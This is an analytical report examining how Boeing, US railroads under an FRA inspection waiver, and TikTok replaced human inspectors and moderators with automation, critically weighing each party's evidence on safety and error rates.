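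The committee also complained to the FAA in 2020 about ten cases in which Boeing had replaced in-person inspection with a mechanic's sign-off or random sampling. In May 2021 the FAA found that Boeing had broken the rules in all ten. Boeing had given inspection authority to manufacturing staff who lacked the right training or certification. The FAA also told Boeing that its quality staff could not verify the results of a functional test, a final check on a system such as the hydraulics, unless they had witnessed the test.

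This is the clearest official finding against the programme. It covers who did the inspecting, but not how many defects escaped as a result. One FAA manager later gave accident investigators the opinion that the removals "could have been impactful" to safety or quality.

Boeing completed an FAA-approved correction plan. It must now assess the risk and obtain a second approval before it hands an inspection to manufacturing staff. Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president of quality, told the investigators "we have undone it" and said she did not think Boeing had properly examined all the risks at the time.

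The FAA told the Senate subcommittee that Boeing employees still inspect their own work in parts of fabrication and sub-assembly in the Puget Sound area and Salt Lake City. It acknowledged an inherent conflict of interest but thought the practice could succeed with good training and surveillance. A procedure that Boeing revised in June 2024 also allows inspectors to rely on data from mechanics and automated equipment, much as they did with the 787 ribbon. Restoring an inspection does not guarantee that anyone carries it out. In May 2024, the FAA opened an investigation into whether Boeing had recorded 787 inspections as complete when employees had not done them.

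### The 787 gaps and the door plug

In 2020 Boeing began to discover gaps in the fuselages of its 787s, and it delivered almost none of the aircraft between that autumn and August 2022. Gates mentions both the gaps and the planned cuts but cites no official finding that one led to the other. The ribbon tool measured a different join from those with the gaps, which is a reason to doubt that ending in-person shimming checks caused them.

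People also often connect the programme with the accident on Alaska Airlines flight 1282. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what had happened at the factory in its accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

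In September 2023 someone at Boeing's Renton factory removed four bolts and opened the plug so that a contractor could replace five faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which lists the steps for putting the parts back, including a check by a quality inspector. Nobody created one. The next day someone closed the plug without the bolts, and because there was no record, no inspector checked it.

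An inspector signed off the rivet job the following day. She told investigators that she had checked that every step on the form was signed but had not looked at the aircraft. The NTSB also found that staff had wrongly marked which steps of the surrounding work they needed to repeat. Correct marking would have led to another visual check of the area, which might have revealed the missing bolts.

Employees also had a chance to notice the missing bolts by accident. On the evening someone closed the plug, employees exchanged text messages about refitting the cabin interior, including a photograph that shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. Those employees were not assigned to look for bolts, and the aircraft left the factory with the bolts still missing.

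The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. The instructions for removals were more than 50 pages long, and Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. The board also criticized Boeing for not assessing the risks of a less experienced workforce after the MAX grounding and the pandemic. None of its 35 findings mentions the inspector cuts. More inspectors might not have prevented the accident, since they would have had no record directing them to look at the plug. Board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems would have caught this type of error even with the proper paperwork.

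According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Presses FAA on Plans to Strengthen Aviation Manufacturing Oversight*, the head of the FAA testified that the agency had been concentrating on audits of Boeing's internal quality programmes and would not have had inspectors on the factory floor at that point. After the accident, the FAA sent more inspectors there, and Boeing added inspections at nine critical points in the build.

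### What would have settled the dispute

Boeing cut some inspectors, but probably far fewer than 900. Automation took over only part of their work, and mechanics' signatures or sampling replaced much of the rest. Boeing's before-and-after figures were counts of recorded defects, not measurements against an independent standard, so they cannot show whether fewer inspections let more mistakes through.

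Boeing could have measured the effect of removing inspections as it removed them. For each type of job, it could have kept the inspection on a random half of the aircraft and dropped it on the other half. A separate team, not told which aircraft had been inspected, would then have rechecked the job on both halves and counted the remaining faults. For the 787 join, the team would have remeasured the gaps with a different instrument and checked the fitted shims. Boeing could then have compared any extra faults with the hours mechanics saved by not waiting for inspectors.

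The return of the inspectors offered a second opportunity to test whether Boeing or the union had been right about the jobs that had gone without inspection. Almost no rejections on those jobs would have supported Boeing, while many would have supported the union. In its statement, the IAM celebrates the restored inspections but does not report what the inspectors found. The Oman Observer's more recent *Boeing tackles quality with a ‘war on defects’* reports that some airlines have seen quality improve since the accident, but Boeing tightened inspections, simplified paperwork and reduced out-of-order work in the same period, so the effect of the inspections is hard to isolate.

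Finished aircraft can be checked directly. After the door-plug accident, operators inspected the plugs on 169 other 737 MAX 9s within about six weeks and found the securing bolts in place on every one. Nobody did the same for the manufacturing tasks that had lost their inspections. The FAA told the Senate subcommittee that it had taken no action on aircraft already in service whose inspections Boeing had assigned to people outside its quality department. Rechecking a random sample of those aircraft, alongside some that inspectors had checked in the usual way, would have shown both sides whether the change let more defects through.

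## American railroads and fewer visual track inspections

In December 2025 the US government allowed railroads to inspect track by eye half as often, as long as they also measured it every month with an automated system. That system detects far fewer kinds of fault than the visual inspections it partly replaces. Boeing's ribbon tool, by contrast, measured the same gaps that inspectors used to check.

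### What inspectors see and what the machine measures

Track inspectors check most main lines twice a week, walking the line or driving along the rails slowly enough to see the track's condition. In a letter opposing the change, twelve U.S. senators (2025) counted 17 kinds of safety issue besides track geometry that inspectors learn to look for, such as broken ties (the crossbeams under the rails), missing spikes and obstructions that a train could hit.

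Track geometry is the position and shape of the rails. Automated systems use lasers and other sensors on a locomotive or railcar to measure how far apart the rails are, how straight and level each one runs, and how much higher one is than the other. Even the senators accepted that these systems find geometry defects better than people do. But they cited the NTSB, which investigated the 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train at Joplin, Montana, and concluded that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track."

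Railroads did not need permission to use the technology. When the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2024), the national railroad regulator, proposed making geometry runs compulsory, it found that every railroad covered by the proposed rule already ran them at least as often as the rule would require, in addition to visual inspections. The waiver lets a railroad do fewer visual inspections, so judging it requires knowing what the skipped inspections would have found.

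Halving the number of inspections doubles the average time it takes to find faults that only a person can see. If an inspector always spots such a fault on the next visit, the average wait rises from under two days to three and a half. If the inspector has only a 50% chance of spotting it on each visit, the average rises from about five days to more than ten. The longer wait hardly matters for a tie that rots over several years, but it could matter for a joint that works loose in a week.

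### What the FRA allowed

Gordon (2025) applied for the waiver in *TGMS Waiver Petition* on behalf of the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group. On 5 December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request for five years.

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Automated geometry runs | At least one a month | At least one a month |
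| Geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Multiclass drop defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Return to the old inspection schedule | After two consecutive months over a limit | From the next inspection week |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours after the run, or 48 for a multiclass drop | 24 hours after validation, or at once for a multiclass drop |

The FRA sorts track into classes. Trains run faster on higher-class track, so it must meet stricter standards. A geometry defect is a condition bad enough that trains must slow to the speed of a lower class until the railroad repairs it. For a multiclass drop defect, they must slow to the speed of a class at least two levels lower.

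People still check what the system flags. A reviewer trained and qualified by the railroad must examine the data, and every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it is an error. Someone must then measure each defect at the track. These checks catch false alarms. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a notice from the track inspectors' union, reports that CSX inspectors could not confirm 33% of the defects the system had flagged. The conditions do not require a similar check of track the system passed as sound, although the FRA may run its own geometry cars over the same routes and compare the results.

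The 24-hour limit also gives railroads more than 24 hours after the run, because it starts only when the reviewer validates the data, and the FRA requires only that the review be prompt. The 72-hour limit the railroads proposed would have started with the run. A railroad that took three days to review its data would therefore have longer to act under the FRA's limit than under the railroads' proposal.

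### When a railroad must return to two inspections a week

After an automated run, the railroad has until Saturday to calculate its two defect rates for each group of routes. If either rate is over the limit, the old inspection schedule resumes the next day and continues until both rates are back within the limits. For example, a group with 1,000 miles tested is allowed up to 20 geometry defects, only one of which may be a multiclass drop. A 21st defect or a second multiclass drop suspends the reduced schedule for the whole group. The FRA rejected a two-month grace period because it did not adequately counter the risk of derailment.

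Railroads propose their own groups of routes, and a group's size strongly affects the result. In a group of 200 miles, a single multiclass drop in a monthly run gives a rate of 0.5 per 100 miles, five times the limit. A large group can hide a bad stretch. Suppose a group has ten 100-mile routes, nine with one defect each and one with 11. The group's rate is exactly 2.0 per 100 miles, so the route with 11 defects keeps its reduced schedule. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions into one group.

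Testing more often also lowers the defect rate per mile tested. In April 2026, before it started using the waiver, CSX found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, or 0.22 per 100 miles. The territory it planned to include has about 4,500 miles of track, so if all the testing took place there, CSX tested each mile about six times. If a single run over that territory had found the same 60 defects, the rate would have been 1.3 per 100 miles. Frequent testing lets crews repair defects sooner, but a low rate does not necessarily mean that the track is deteriorating slowly.

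To prevent railroads from manipulating the figures, the FRA's decision forbids them to lower the speed limit just before a run and raise it again afterwards without doing any repairs. With a lower limit, the track would only have to meet the standard for a lower class.

A more basic weakness is that both limits count only defects the machine can measure. If the number of missing spikes doubled, neither rate would change until the rails moved, and the reduced schedule would continue. Railroads must report the defects their inspectors find, but no number of reported defects automatically restores the second weekly inspection. The FRA can pause a railroad's waiver if track faults cause derailments, or if its own inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to act.

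Other industries could copy a rule that restores human checks automatically, but it works only if they still employ people who can do the checks. A railroad that exceeds a limit must double its required visual inspections within days, but the waiver doesn't require it to keep a minimum number of inspectors. Boeing faced the same problem when it had to resume inspecting its grounding work.

### The test programmes and the 4.54 figure

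Supporters of the waiver often cite a result from BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads. According to *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2023), a federal appeals court ruling, automated inspection found 4.54 defects per 100 miles and manual inspection found 0.01, a ratio of 454 to one.

The figures almost certainly cover only geometry defects. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press article, quotes BNSF describing the technology as better at "detecting geometry defects". CSX's figures also support this reading. In April its inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles of visual inspection, or 0.44 per 100 miles, none of them geometry defects.

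The comparison is good evidence that the machine finds many more geometry defects per mile than people do. Inspectors who cover the same track four times as often will find fewer new defects per mile, which explains part of the gap but not a ratio of 454. Neither number is a detection rate, because nobody established how many geometry defects the track had. The comparison also leaves out loose joints and rotten ties, so it cannot show what a railroad loses by sending inspectors out less often.

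BNSF's test also used more technology than the waiver requires. The Federal Railroad Administration (2018) approved a test plan that cut visual inspections of main lines to two a month but required at least two geometry runs a month and at least two automated optical inspections. The waiver requires one geometry run and no optical inspection.

Norfolk Southern (2025) describes a more informative test on 1,042 miles of its track between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The automated system covered the track at least three times a month throughout. The railroad required two visual inspections a week for three months, then one a week for three months, and then two a month for a year. Geometry defects fell from 0.11 per 100 miles to 0.04 and then to 0.02.

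Those rates are based on very few defects. If the railroad tested the whole stretch exactly three times a month, it found about ten defects in the first phase, four in the second and seven or eight in the third. The difference between ten and four could easily be chance, though the low rate over the final year probably is not. The most likely explanation is that crews kept repairing what the machine found. Norfolk Southern did not report a comparison stretch that kept its twice-weekly inspections, so the test cannot separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of fewer inspections.

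One result of the test counts against the union's fears. The FRA gathered its own data on the same track and, according to Norfolk Southern, told an advisory committee that visual defects had also decreased as the test went on. Such an outside inspection is close to an independent standard, which neither Boeing nor the FAA had.

Norfolk Southern also reports that inspectors used the time they saved to examine switches and crossings, which accounted for 75% of the defects found in the first phase and 89% in the third. But that share could have risen because inspectors found fewer defects elsewhere. For example, if they found 75 defects in switches and crossings in both phases, while the number found in ordinary track fell from 25 to 9, the share would still rise from 75% to 89%.

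The test reduced required visual inspections by about three-quarters without cutting staff, and the hours that employees occupied the track fell by only 17%. The results therefore apply to a railroad that gives its inspectors other work on the track, but may not apply to one that lays them off.

Gordon's figures show that geometry defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles across all the pilot programmes. The industry average was 5.91, so the railroads had tested the technology on track that was already better than most. In 2023 the FRA concluded cautiously that the automated system had "potential safety benefits". It noted that several railroads had never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their tests could not show what happens when a railroad does.

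### The union's objections and the industry's replies

The track inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), supports automated inspection as an addition to visual inspections. Its president, Tony Cardwell, calls the technology "a glorified tape measure". The union says 74% of the defects inspectors identify are of kinds the system was not designed to detect. It sometimes applies this figure to all track defects, which doesn't follow, because inspectors miss many geometry defects, and counting those would raise the share the system was designed to detect.

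Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads replies that the system detects other faults through their effects. If ties rot or the stones beneath them shift, the rails eventually move and the track's geometry changes. This is a good answer for slow deterioration, but a missing fastener may not move the rail until several more have failed.

Norfolk Southern also says it has better ways to find the remaining faults. It examines ties with X-rays, and the law will still require special inspections after storms and floods, which cause most washouts and obstructions. During its 18-month test, the required visual inspections found no broken rails. The signal system detected most of the breaks, and a monitor on a vehicle detected another. A welder and a track-repair gang each found one while doing other jobs, although the gang had caused the break it found. A supervisor found the last one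 during an extra inspection. These results weaken the case for scheduled inspections, but they also show that it is useful to have people on the track for other reasons, because they can find breaks too.

The union's safety director, Roy Morrison, argues that inspectors who cover the same line twice a week know it so well that they often sense a problem before they can identify it. If he is right, fewer visits would also make each visit less effective, and faults would go unnoticed for more than twice as long. Norfolk Southern's test is some evidence against this, but a year may be too short for experienced inspectors to lose that familiarity.

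The union is defending its members' jobs, and the railroads have money at stake. Norfolk Southern calculated that cutting patrols from eight a month to two would make room for about eight to 18 more trains a month on a single-track line. Cutting patrols also has a safety benefit, because fewer inspectors are exposed to passing trains. The FRA invited railroads to measure whether injuries fell, but CSX declined to report any of the optional measures.

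### The first months under the waiver

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, on about 2,200 miles of track. BNSF followed on its southern territory on 5 April and planned to add its northern territory on 5 July, for a total of almost 24,000 miles. CSX scheduled its start for 1 July. BMWED expected these routes to make up nearly a third of the largest railroads' track.

The railroads must send the FRA monthly reports, which the agency is to publish with its own analysis. According to BMWED, the first reports showed that inspectors on BNSF's southern territory found 2,560 defects and the automated system found 157. On Union Pacific, the numbers were about 610 and 90. These counts favour the inspectors because they include every kind of defect, though the union presents them as evidence against the automated system. BNSF's 4.54 figure has the opposite bias because it counts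 only geometry defects.

BNSF's figures from before it started using the waiver allow a fairer comparison. Inspectors found 7,142 defects, of which only 156 concerned geometry. The automated system found 719 geometry defects, almost five times as many, but about 98% of the defects inspectors found were of kinds the system does not check for. Inspectors also found at least 42 multiclass drops in geometry, while the system found ten. Some of the drops inspectors found may have been on crossovers and diverging tracks, which the waiver does not require the system to test. The monthly automated run evidently does not make inspectors redundant, even for serious geometry defects.

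Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) likewise reports that the system found five times as many geometry defects as visual inspection. The company says 96% of the defects inspectors found on waiver routes could safely wait for routine maintenance. It also says inspectors found more than 2,100 defects across its network. If the same percentage applies there, more than 80 of those defects could not safely wait.

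BMWED's open letter *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that three Union Pacific route groups exceeded the multiclass limit in the first month. Union Pacific had divided its territory into ten groups averaging about 220 miles, so one multiclass defect in a monthly run would have put a group over the limit. The letter does not mention whether the company returned to two inspections a week on those routes. It also reports that the automated runs missed more than 1,000 miles on BNSF and more than 100 on Union Pacific.

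The same letter reports three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver territory in just over a month. The company reported in September that track faults had caused no derailments there. Both can be true, since trains also derail for other reasons. Five months without a track-caused derailment is weak evidence of safety. If these routes normally averaged one such derailment in that time and the waiver doubled the risk, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing none. BNSF's first report contained no derailment data, according to the union, although the waiver requires a list of derailments.

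Comparing derailments before and after the waiver will not show the effect of fewer visual inspections on its own. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* reports that derailments fell by 13.6% that year, before any railroad used the new waiver, so a further fall in 2026 might have happened anyway. Local clusters of derailments can also mislead. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) describes four derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, two of them after the waiver began to cover the line on 2 August, but Norfolk Southern told the newspaper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region.

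Neither Union Pacific nor BMWED has said how many inspectors the railroads employed before and after the change. They also disagree about how much inspection continues. The union says it received confirmation that Union Pacific had cut visual inspections on the waiver routes to one a week, the minimum the waiver allows. The company says it inspects more than that and that its coverage rose from 17,000 track miles in March to 29,000 in June. The FRA requires railroads to report how far they have reduced visual inspections, but not how many inspectors they still employ.

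Congress may end the experiment before the FRA can learn much from it. In May 2026 a House committee voted 35 to 31 to add a requirement for twice-weekly visual inspections to a transport bill, according to BMWED (2026). The amendment, published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, would also forbid waivers for any alternative method that cannot detect every condition the safety rules treat as a defect. A geometry system could not qualify because it detects only geometry defects. The bill was still awaiting a full House vote in early summer, according to Roads & Bridges' *The Road Ahead for the BUILD America 250 Act*.

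## TikTok's replacement of content moderators

Railroads still send someone to measure each defect that the machine flags. At TikTok, the short-video app developed by the Chinese company ByteDance, software removes most rule-breaking material without a human check. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union (EU), 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade news site Social Media Today. It had 3,738 people moderating EU content, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

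EU law makes TikTok publish staffing and error figures, so the fall in its moderator numbers is unusually well documented. But the error figures mostly cover material that TikTok wrongly took down, not harmful material that it left up.

### From upload to appeal

TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) required, describes how the company moderates videos. Software examines each new video while only the uploader can see it. Image-recognition models look for objects such as the emblems of extremist groups, other tools check the text and sound, and a matching system recognises copies of videos that TikTok has already removed. The software removes clear violations itself and sends doubtful videos to a moderator.

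A published video can still reach a moderator if a user reports it or if it passes certain numbers of views. Moderators may never see a harmful video that few people watch and nobody reports.

An uploader can appeal a removal, and a user who reported a video can appeal TikTok's decision to leave it up. Moderators decide at least some of these appeals.

Moderators make mistakes too, so platforms check their work. Typically, a second person reviews a sample of the same videos, ideally without seeing the first moderator's decision.

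### What a smaller team stops seeing

Moderation software usually gives each video a score for how likely it is to break a rule. Suppose a platform removes everything that scores above 95 out of 100, publishes everything below 60 and has moderators judge the videos in between. If it loses half its moderators, the rest can't review all of those videos. The platform could publish everything below 80, but then no moderator would check the harmful videos that score between 60 and 80. Or it could remove everything above 80 and take down more harmless videos. Uploaders will complain about the harmless videos it removes, but the harmful ones it publishes may draw no complaints.

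Moderators also notice problems they were not looking for. While reviewing a popular but harmless video, a moderator may notice a new code word in the comments. TikTok's 2023 report mentions "rapidly evolving alternative vocabulary" around elections, and this vocabulary can differ by country and language. Until somebody notices such a word and adds it to the software's lists, the software may not send videos that use it for human review.

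TikTok has few moderators to spare in small languages. At the end of 2023 it had 2,334 people moderating in English, 837 in German and 162 in Dutch, but only ten in Latvian, nine in Lithuanian and seven in Estonian. Its total number of moderators has fallen by about 41% since the first half of 2024. If the Estonian team had shrunk in proportion, it would have about four people. Working 40 hours a week each, without holidays, they could not keep one person on duty around the clock.

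### Moderators write the answers that test the software

Developers also use moderators' decisions to train the software. They collect videos that people have labelled, for example as "allowed" or "hate speech", train the software on most of them, and use the rest to test whether it assigns the same labels. According to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, AI models learn to filter harmful content from the decisions moderators make. TikTok also reports that moderators' feedback improves its models.

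Such a test measures how often the software's labels match the moderators'. If moderators don't recognise a new slang term for a drug, they will label videos that use it "allowed". The software will learn from those labels to allow such videos too, and the test will count these errors as correct answers.

A smaller team of moderators produces fewer labels for testing the software, and old labels become less useful as users find new ways around the rules. If moderators mainly see videos that the software has flagged, their labels also provide little information about the harmful videos it missed. TikTok's software picks out suspicious video frames for moderators, which saves them time but may encourage automation bias and so make their labels a less independent test of the software.

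A small team of specialists with enough time may produce better labels than a large team in a hurry. Net Influencer, a trade publication, reports that TikTok described its July 2026 restructuring as a move from front-line tasks to specialised roles that require more judgment. But to find out what the software misses, those specialists would also need to review a random sample of the videos it had approved.

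### The cuts from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, TikTok dismissed its entire team of 300 moderators in the Netherlands, according to *Lay-off of TikTok’s entire content moderation team in the Netherlands* (Van Sparrentak, 2024), a question from a member of the European Parliament. In October, TikTok told at least 125 of its roughly 500 British employees in moderation and other safety roles that they might lose their jobs, according to *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2024). The article also cites a Reuters report that TikTok was laying off about 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators.

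TikTok's email to British staff mentioned both "advanced technology" and closer collaboration with "third-party partners", so the company did not attribute the cuts to AI alone. One British moderator told the Bureau that some roles had already moved to countries with much lower pay.

In 2025, TikTok planned to replace about 150 trust and safety employees in Berlin, who write and enforce its content rules. TechCentral.ie's *TikTok replaces 150 German employees with AI* (2025) reports that their work went to AI and to moderators from outside the company. TikTok also put 439 posts at risk in London that year, and Sky News understood that agency workers in other countries would replace some of those moderators.

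In July 2026 TikTok announced about 300 job cuts in Dublin, its European centre for trust and safety. Most were in trust and safety, and TikTok cited AI and automation among its plans, according to the EU agency Eurofound's factsheet *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). The 300 is a net figure, since the Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that TikTok would also create 320 posts, which implies it was eliminating about 620.

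The Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok* reports that the company planned to restructure its "AI data service and operations team" in Dublin and move quality assurance to other regional hubs. The data team's name suggests that it prepares the labels that give the software its answers. If so, TikTok was reorganizing that team at the same time as the people who check the moderators.

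TikTok also cut staff at other offices that summer. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports cuts in Singapore, and *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the closure affected moderators.

None of these announcements separates the jobs that AI took over from those that went to contractors or other countries. The difference matters because a contractor in Manila who speaks fluent German and follows German politics may catch as much as an employee in Berlin, but if software takes over the job, nobody looks at a video unless it is flagged, reported or popular.

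Announced cuts can also differ greatly from actual ones, as they did at Boeing. In March 2025 TikTok notified the Irish authorities of about 300 job losses in Dublin, but by September it expected only about 30 people to leave and was recruiting for 70 posts.

### TikTok's evidence and its critics

TikTok's main argument is that its software already removes most violating content and does so sooner. The company told the Bureau in 2024 that automated systems removed 80% of violating content and that it expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year. For the second quarter of 2026, it reported that automated systems removed more than 97% of the 188 million videos taken down worldwide.

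Software also spares people from watching disturbing videos. RMIT describes moderators having to watch beheadings and child abuse, and mentions 140 former moderators at one contractor who were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Even if software were no better than people at finding such videos, sparing moderators this harm would be a good reason to let it remove the obvious ones.

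In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator who worked at TikTok for three years, says moderators protect the public from content the software misses, including terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Her claim is compatible with TikTok's 97% figure, which is the share of removed videos that software removed. If software removes 97 videos and moderators remove three, that share is 97% whether they missed one harmful video or 100.

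British unions and online-safety campaigners, including the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, asked Parliament in an open letter to investigate the London cuts. They wrote that the redundancies were "effectively ending content moderation in London". City AM's *TikTok sheds London staff in major AI push* quotes the moderators' union calling the replacement AI "hastily developed" and "immature". The unions did not publish detection rates for the old or the new system. They also objected that TikTok had announced the cuts eight days before a vote on union recognition. TikTok strongly rejected the letter's claims.

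TikTok later gave a parliamentary committee more detailed evidence in a letter comparing the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024. Removals rose from 153 million videos to 175 million, and removals of misinformation more than doubled. The share of removals made before anyone had watched the video rose from 80.1% to 93%.

These figures show that TikTok's systems removed about 163 million videos before anyone saw them, up from 123 million. But the share of removals that happened before the first view could also have risen from 80.1% to 93% partly because moderators found fewer harmful videos. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos. Software removes 800 before anyone watches them, and moderators later find 150 of the remaining 200. About 84% of removals then happen before the first view. If a smaller team of moderators finds only 50, that share rises to 94%, even though the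 number of harmful videos left up triples from 50 to 150.

The number of videos TikTok removed after somebody had watched them fell from about 30 million to 12 million. Better software could have caused this drop, but so could a team that found fewer of the software's mistakes. The letter also reports that violating videos fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of all those published. This drop is equally hard to interpret if TikTok counted only the violations it found.

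### Staffing and error rates in the EU reports

The DSA reports allow a comparison over a longer period. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that very large platforms must report their moderation staff by official EU language, and those moderators' qualifications and training. TikTok summarized its later reports in news posts, including TikTok (2024) and *Digital Services Act* (2025). Euronews (2024) and Social Media Today also covered these reports.

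| Period | People moderating EU content | Share removed automatically | Automated decisions TikTok counts as accurate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 6,287 | 49% | 98.6% | TikTok |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 6,354 | 80% (videos) | 99.1% | TikTok, Euronews, Social Media Today |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 5,807 | – | 99.1% | Social Media Today |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 26% fewer than in September 2023 | – | 99.2% | Social Media Today, TikTok |
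| Jul–Dec 2025 | 3,674 | 93.8% | 97.6% | Social Media Today, Social Media Today |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 3,738 | 94.1% | – | Social Media Today |

While the number of moderators fell, TikTok's EU audience grew from about 150 million monthly users in the first half of 2024 to 189 million two years later. The number of users per moderator therefore rose from about 24,000 to about 51,000. The 2023 report does not count employees and contractors separately, so it is unclear from the totals how much of the later fall in moderators came from outsourcing.

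The drop in accuracy shown in the table is not good evidence that the cuts did harm, because TikTok changed what it counted in the same period. Accuracy in the table holds steady through the first cuts, then the error rate rises from 0.8% in the first half of 2025 to 2.4% in the second, after the Berlin and London announcements. In that second half, TikTok also began to include comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and total removals rose from about 28 million to 112 million. If accuracy had stayed at 99.2% for everything counted before and been about 97% for the additional items, the overall figure would still have fallen to 97.6%.

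Even a single category can be hard to follow over time. Social Media Today reports that automated detection of youth-safety violations rose from 38% in 2023 to 77% in the first half of 2025. But TikTok's own report for the last quarter of 2023 lists only 12,001 automated removals out of 1.9 million in that category, or less than 1%. A change in what TikTok counted or a mistake in the report could explain the difference.

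Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision that affects a user. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 and found problems with the consistency and completeness of all eight platforms' data. TikTok sent no records on 36 days, and its median delay in sending them was 17.6 days. X's median delay was 30.9 days, while YouTube generally took one day and LinkedIn almost no time.

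### Why appeals reveal one kind of mistake

Even if TikTok counted the same things every time, the accuracy column would leave out errors that were never corrected, because TikTok counts an automated decision as accurate unless it later overturns the decision. Suppose software removes 1,000 videos, 100 of them wrongly. If only 20 of those 100 uploaders appeal and 14 win, the reported error rate would be 1.4%, the same as in late 2023, although the software was wrong 10% of the time.

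The accuracy calculation also leaves out harmful videos that the software never acted on. It covers only material that was taken down or restricted, so it is related to the false-alarm rate and does not measure the share of harmful videos that the software catches. For example, software that removed one obviously illegal video and published a million others would score 100%.

Appeals can reveal videos that moderation missed, because users can contest a decision to leave a video up, but few appeals do so. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok received 1,588,819 appeals from uploaders and 221,090 from users who had reported something. It reversed 945,095 removals or restrictions on appeal, about 73 times the 12,976 items it took down after reporters' appeals.

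That ratio does not mean that TikTok made 73 times as many wrongful removals as misses, because wrongful removals are more likely to be appealed. The uploader of a removed video gets a notice, knows the video well and wants it back. A missed video is corrected on appeal only if someone sees it, recognises that it breaks a rule, reports it and objects when TikTok disagrees. A teenager who watches a video promoting self-harm may not recognise that it breaks a rule or report it, and people who share terrorist propaganda with one another don't want to report it. Customer-service figures can also miss errors, because a customer who gives up on a chatbot can be counted as one whose problem it solved.

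A fall in appeals or in successful appeals cannot show that a platform still catches AI errors as well as it did before a staffing cut, because its published accuracy can improve while moderation gets worse. If a platform short of moderators publishes more doubtful videos, it will wrongly remove fewer of them and receive fewer appeals from uploaders. The success rate of appeals could also fall because the remaining moderators have less time for each one and uphold the software's decision more often.

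Outside bodies catch some of these mistakes. The DSA lets users take a dispute to an independent settlement body. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 173 such appeals in the second half of 2024. The bodies closed 59, disagreeing with TikTok in 17, agreeing in 13 and settling the rest without a formal decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of the cases it decided about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube up to August 2025. Some of these cases involved hate speech that a platform had left online. But users chose which cases to bring, and the centre ruled for the user whenever a platform failed to send it the content, so its figures don't measure the platforms' overall error rates.

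### What regulators and members of Parliament asked

In October 2025, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risks to users and whether contractors would take over the moderators' work. LBC, a British radio station, reported that the committee thought greater use of AI "directly contradicts" TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators.

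TikTok replied that its analysis showed a "positive impact on user safety". Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that the company shared neither the data nor the risk assessment behind this conclusion. Onwurah said TikTok had "come up empty". TikTok answered that it publishes moderation statistics every quarter and that it removed more than 90% of violating content before anyone viewed it, a figure that is again a share of only the content TikTok removed.

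The DSA, which the European Commission enforces on the largest platforms, sets no minimum number of moderators. Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the law has no specific rules on moderation resources. It requires platforms to apply their own rules diligently, reduce systemic risks and involve qualified staff in handling complaints. The Commission said it was in close contact with TikTok about the cuts. Unlike the American rules for critical aircraft maintenance, the DSA does not require a second check, so software can remove or publish a video by itself.

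The Dutch government asked about the number of moderators. According to Euronews (2024), TikTok promised in November 2024 that the Dutch layoffs would not affect its total number of EU moderators, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* adds that it promised "no major changes" in the number for each language group. TikTok's next count, for the end of December, was 547 lower than the previous one, and over the following year the total fell by more than 2,000 more. The Dutch interior ministry also commissioned a study of the best moderation methods, with results due in autumn 2025.

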